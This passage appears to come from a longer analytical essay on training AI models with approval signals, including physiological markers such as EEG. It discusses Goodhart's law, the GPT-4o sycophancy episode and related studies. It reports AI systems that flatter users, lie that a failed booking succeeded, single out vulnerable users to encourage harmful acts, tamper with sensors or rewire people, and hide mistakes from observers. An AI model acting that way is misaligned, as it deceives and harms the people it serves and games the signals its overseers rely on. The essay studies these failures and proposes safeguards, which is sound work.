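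Hibbard (2006) dropped the idea of permanently fixing the machine's ability to recognise emotions, but kept long-term human happiness as the reward. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version, in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any person and keeps updating that ability. In a further message (2006), Hibbard argued that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this consensus. Yudkowsky had already objected that if agreement becomes the reward, tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

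Hibbard was right that capable systems can learn human categories. Today's language models can easily explain why a smiley isn't a happy person. But this knowledge doesn't change what training rewards. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the model could still do the sums, but it learned to begin its answers with "Certainly" because that earned a reward. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger on what a system will pursue, although it doesn't show that a smiley-filled galaxy is likely.

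Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) sided with Hibbard. Loosemore argued that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning could go wrong, and would treat people's protests against a plan as evidence of a mistake. Designers could also make the machine check its plans with people before acting. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to do so. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult people before it acts would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

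Whether people's approval can stop a machine from rewiring them depends on how the check works. A machine that needs people's consent before it acts also needs their consent to rewire them, but if it is trained to maximise their satisfaction as a score, rewiring them raises the score. Similarly, when a person wearing an EEG headband watches a robot, a rule that the robot must stop whenever the headband detects an error signal limits what it can do, whereas a penalty for each signal gives it a reason to prevent the signals.

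Hibbard later accepted part of the criticism. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might lead a machine to alter people to make them express more happiness. He proposed judging every possible future by people's current values instead. Suppose a woman rates her present life at 0.6 and a life on a euphoric drug at 0.1, but would rate the drugged life at 1.0 once she was living it. A machine would give her the drug if it maximised her future ratings, but not if it used her present ones.

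This remedy requires an accurate model of how she would judge futures she has never experienced. A headband can't provide those judgements, because it records only her reactions to what she is experiencing.

A machine could also tamper with its sensors instead of with people. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with this kind of self-deception by having the machine calculate its score from a learned model of the world. The method depends on some assumptions about the world.

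### Goodhart's law

These worries are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, if a health service judges hospitals by how quickly they treat patients after admission, a hospital can improve its figures by keeping patients waiting outside in ambulances.

A marker can therefore pass a test on ordinary answers and still fail as a reward. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers for a company. Of these, 500 are useful and score 6 on the marker, 450 are useless and score 3, and 50 are useless but flattering and score 9. If the company keeps the 550 highest-scoring answers, the useful share rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and the marker appears to work well. If it keeps only the top 50, none are useful. Keeping only the top 50 selects much more strongly for high scores,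 as long training does.

### Three kinds of failure

Yudkowsky's mannequins and his euphoric drug illustrate different problems. The mannequins produce a high score on the detector although nobody is happy. With the drug, the detector may correctly register that people feel good, but the drug is bad for them. A machine that rewires people or tampers with its sensor manipulates the source of its reward.

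An answer can make a physiological marker falsely indicate approval, for example by making the reader clench her jaw or by making her angry. If the decoder receives the text as well as the physiological signal, as Harada and Oseki's did, the assistant might only have to learn which words the decoder associates with preferred texts.

Better sensors can reduce this problem, and so can regularly retraining the decoder on the assistant's new answers, much as Hibbard suggested in 2004. But the company needs other evidence of what readers thought to discover that the decoder has gone wrong.

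Better sensors don't help when people are pleased by something that is bad for them. Suppose a man feels fine and asks whether he can stop taking his blood pressure tablets. The assistant says yes, and he is relieved. A perfect marker of momentary liking would record his relief, and the assistant would be rewarded for dangerous advice. A less accurate marker would reward that advice less consistently, so improving the sensor could make this failure worse. Hibbard's human consensus wouldn't help either, because anyone watching the man would agree that he was pleased.

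Because the FRN depends partly on what a reader expected, an assistant could manipulate it through conversation alone, improving it by lowering her expectations. In a simple model where the response equals value minus expectation, a good answer (worth 1) produces a response of 0.1 when she expects 0.9. If the assistant first warns her that it probably can't help, and her expectation falls to 0.4, the same answer produces a response of 0.6.

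A robot that loses reward for every ErrP could learn to make its mistakes where the person watching can't see them. An assistant rewarded for a reader's asymmetry score could even tell her to adjust her headband, since moving an electrode can change the score. It can learn this trick only if it sometimes tries it during training, so common habits such as flattery are a more immediate concern.

### Signals that people can't fake

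A reaction that people can't fake protects a company from dishonest raters, but a system can still learn which outputs produce the reaction.

*MindPilot* (2026) describes software that does this kind of learning openly. It shows people images, reads features of their EEG and uses them to refine the next images. It needs no theory of how the brain produces the response. The researchers report that it could optimise chosen EEG features, and they tested an EEG-driven version with people in a mental-matching task. In a separate emotion-regulation task, the software used people's ratings instead of their EEG, so the study doesn't show that a system can steer feelings by EEG alone.

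### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

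OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were only one of several rewards, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because sycophantic behaviour can itself win approval. A company that trained an assistant on readers' EEG and then used the same signal to decide whether to release it would repeat this mistake.

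OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once and hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects, so the episode is weaker evidence about user ratings than a controlled comparison would be. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

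### Models that learned to exploit some users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of such feedback under controlled conditions. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from other language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, training made those the users had liked more likely and those they had disliked less likely.

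In one task, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. Rewards based on headband readings would probably have reinforced the lie too, since people are relieved to hear that their trip is booked.

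In another task, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2 per cent of users gave good feedback when the model encouraged them. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. The descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent, but the result was similar when the descriptions contained other cues.

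A company could easily miss this. Suppose the share of conversations with good feedback rises from 30 to 90 per cent among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and stays the same among the rest. The overall share then rises by only 1.2 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem in Williams's models either.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

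The study's main weakness is that the users were simulated and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the feedback in another task was unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether an answer was correct. The result for the 2 per cent is still worrying, because it requires only a few users to reward harmful behaviour.

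Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder for a model to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. The model could still learn tricks that work on most people. A company could therefore reduce the risk by collecting physiological markers from anonymous raters instead of from users whose history the assistant remembers. But the company could then no longer use the markers to adapt the assistant to each user, which is one of the attractions of wearing a sensor.

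### Sycophancy in 2026

More recent measurements are less alarming. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same questions about 30 economic and social decisions. Each message stated which way the user was leaning. Every model, including the leading models of September 2026, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

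The researchers also asked 1,500 people to make some of these decisions, with or without advice from an AI model. In the ordinary version, about 62 per cent of the model's arguments supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no advice. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, 77 per cent of the arguments were supportive. This version did not clearly narrow or widen the gap, and participants found it slightly less useful and enjoyable.

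This is evidence that pursuing approval doesn't have to make assistants ever more sycophantic. It doesn't show that approval-based rewards are harmless, because companies have also been working to reduce sycophancy, and the two pressures may roughly cancel out. The study also covered only short conversations about set decisions, and someone who talks to an assistant about a broken marriage every night might respond differently.

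Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI models to be sycophantic and allow for it. People can do this when they make a decision or give a rating, but the correction may come too late to affect a reaction that a sensor records within seconds. If so, training on physiological markers would remove an existing protection against flattery.

Measurements of sycophancy also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models changed 46 per cent of their answers after a user merely asked "are you sure?", and another in which sycophancy differed considerably between questions and assertions from the user. It also reports a concern that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann did check, and found that their automated ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

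All this evidence concerns clicks, ratings, written conversations and simulated feedback, so applying it to physiological markers is an inference. The inference is reasonable for a marker that responds to pleasure, such as a smile, because flattery can produce pleasure. It is weaker for frontal asymmetry, which hardly responds to pleasure in most experiments. A system trained on frontal asymmetry might learn to provoke muscle activity, eye movements or anger before it learned to flatter.

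### Using approval signals more safely

A company could combine the marker with other rewards, such as checks for accuracy. GPT-4o shows that this isn't enough, because a new reward can weaken the others. Capping how much the marker can contribute gives more protection.

Suppose the other rewards give an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.5. The marker has a weight of 0.1, and its readings are 1 for the honest answer and 3 for the flattering one. The honest answer then totals 1.1 and the flattering one 0.8. If the system later learns a kind of flattery that raises the marker to 8, the flattering answer totals 1.3 and overtakes the honest one. Capping the marker's contribution at 0.2 would keep the flattering answer's total at or below 0.7. If the marker is a probability between 0 and 1, its weight already caps its contribution.

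The cap works only if the other rewards penalize the flattering answer for its flaws. If both answers get 1.0 from those rewards, the flattering one wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

To find such errors, the company could check the marker against users' considered judgement, for example by asking them a few weeks later whether they still think an answer was good. To detect bias rather than noise, the company should compare the two throughout training and stop if they diverge. Suppose the share of answers that users later endorse falls from 60 to 55 per cent while the marker rises. The company would need about 1,500 follow-ups before the change and 1,500 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall.

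Harm to a few users is much harder to detect this way. If endorsement falls from 60 to 10 per cent among 2 per cent of users, overall endorsement falls by only one point, and the company would need about 38,000 follow-ups both before and after to detect the change. If it could identify the vulnerable users in advance, about 20 before and 20 after would be enough. It should therefore look separately at people who might be at risk, such as very heavy users.

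Later judgements aren't perfect either, because an assistant can change what a person wants. Someone who has become dependent on its praise may still endorse that praise a month later. A simple version of Hibbard's 2014 remedy would be to ask people beforehand how they want the assistant to behave. The woman with the grant application might have said she wanted to hear about any serious problem, however unwelcome.

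The most cautious option is to keep the marker out of training and use it only to choose conversations for review. Displeasure is an obvious reason to review one, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Strong approval can also be a reason. If a user is delighted with an answer that an automatic check flags as doubtful, a reviewer should find out whether the assistant misled her.

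The marker could still influence the assistant indirectly. If the company trains the assistant to avoid whatever reviewers see most often, or releases whichever version produces the fewest alarms, the company again favours systems that avoid triggering the marker. Choosing among five versions influences the assistant far less than training on millions of reactions. But OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update was a single choice of this kind, and it relied on how much users seemed to like the new version.
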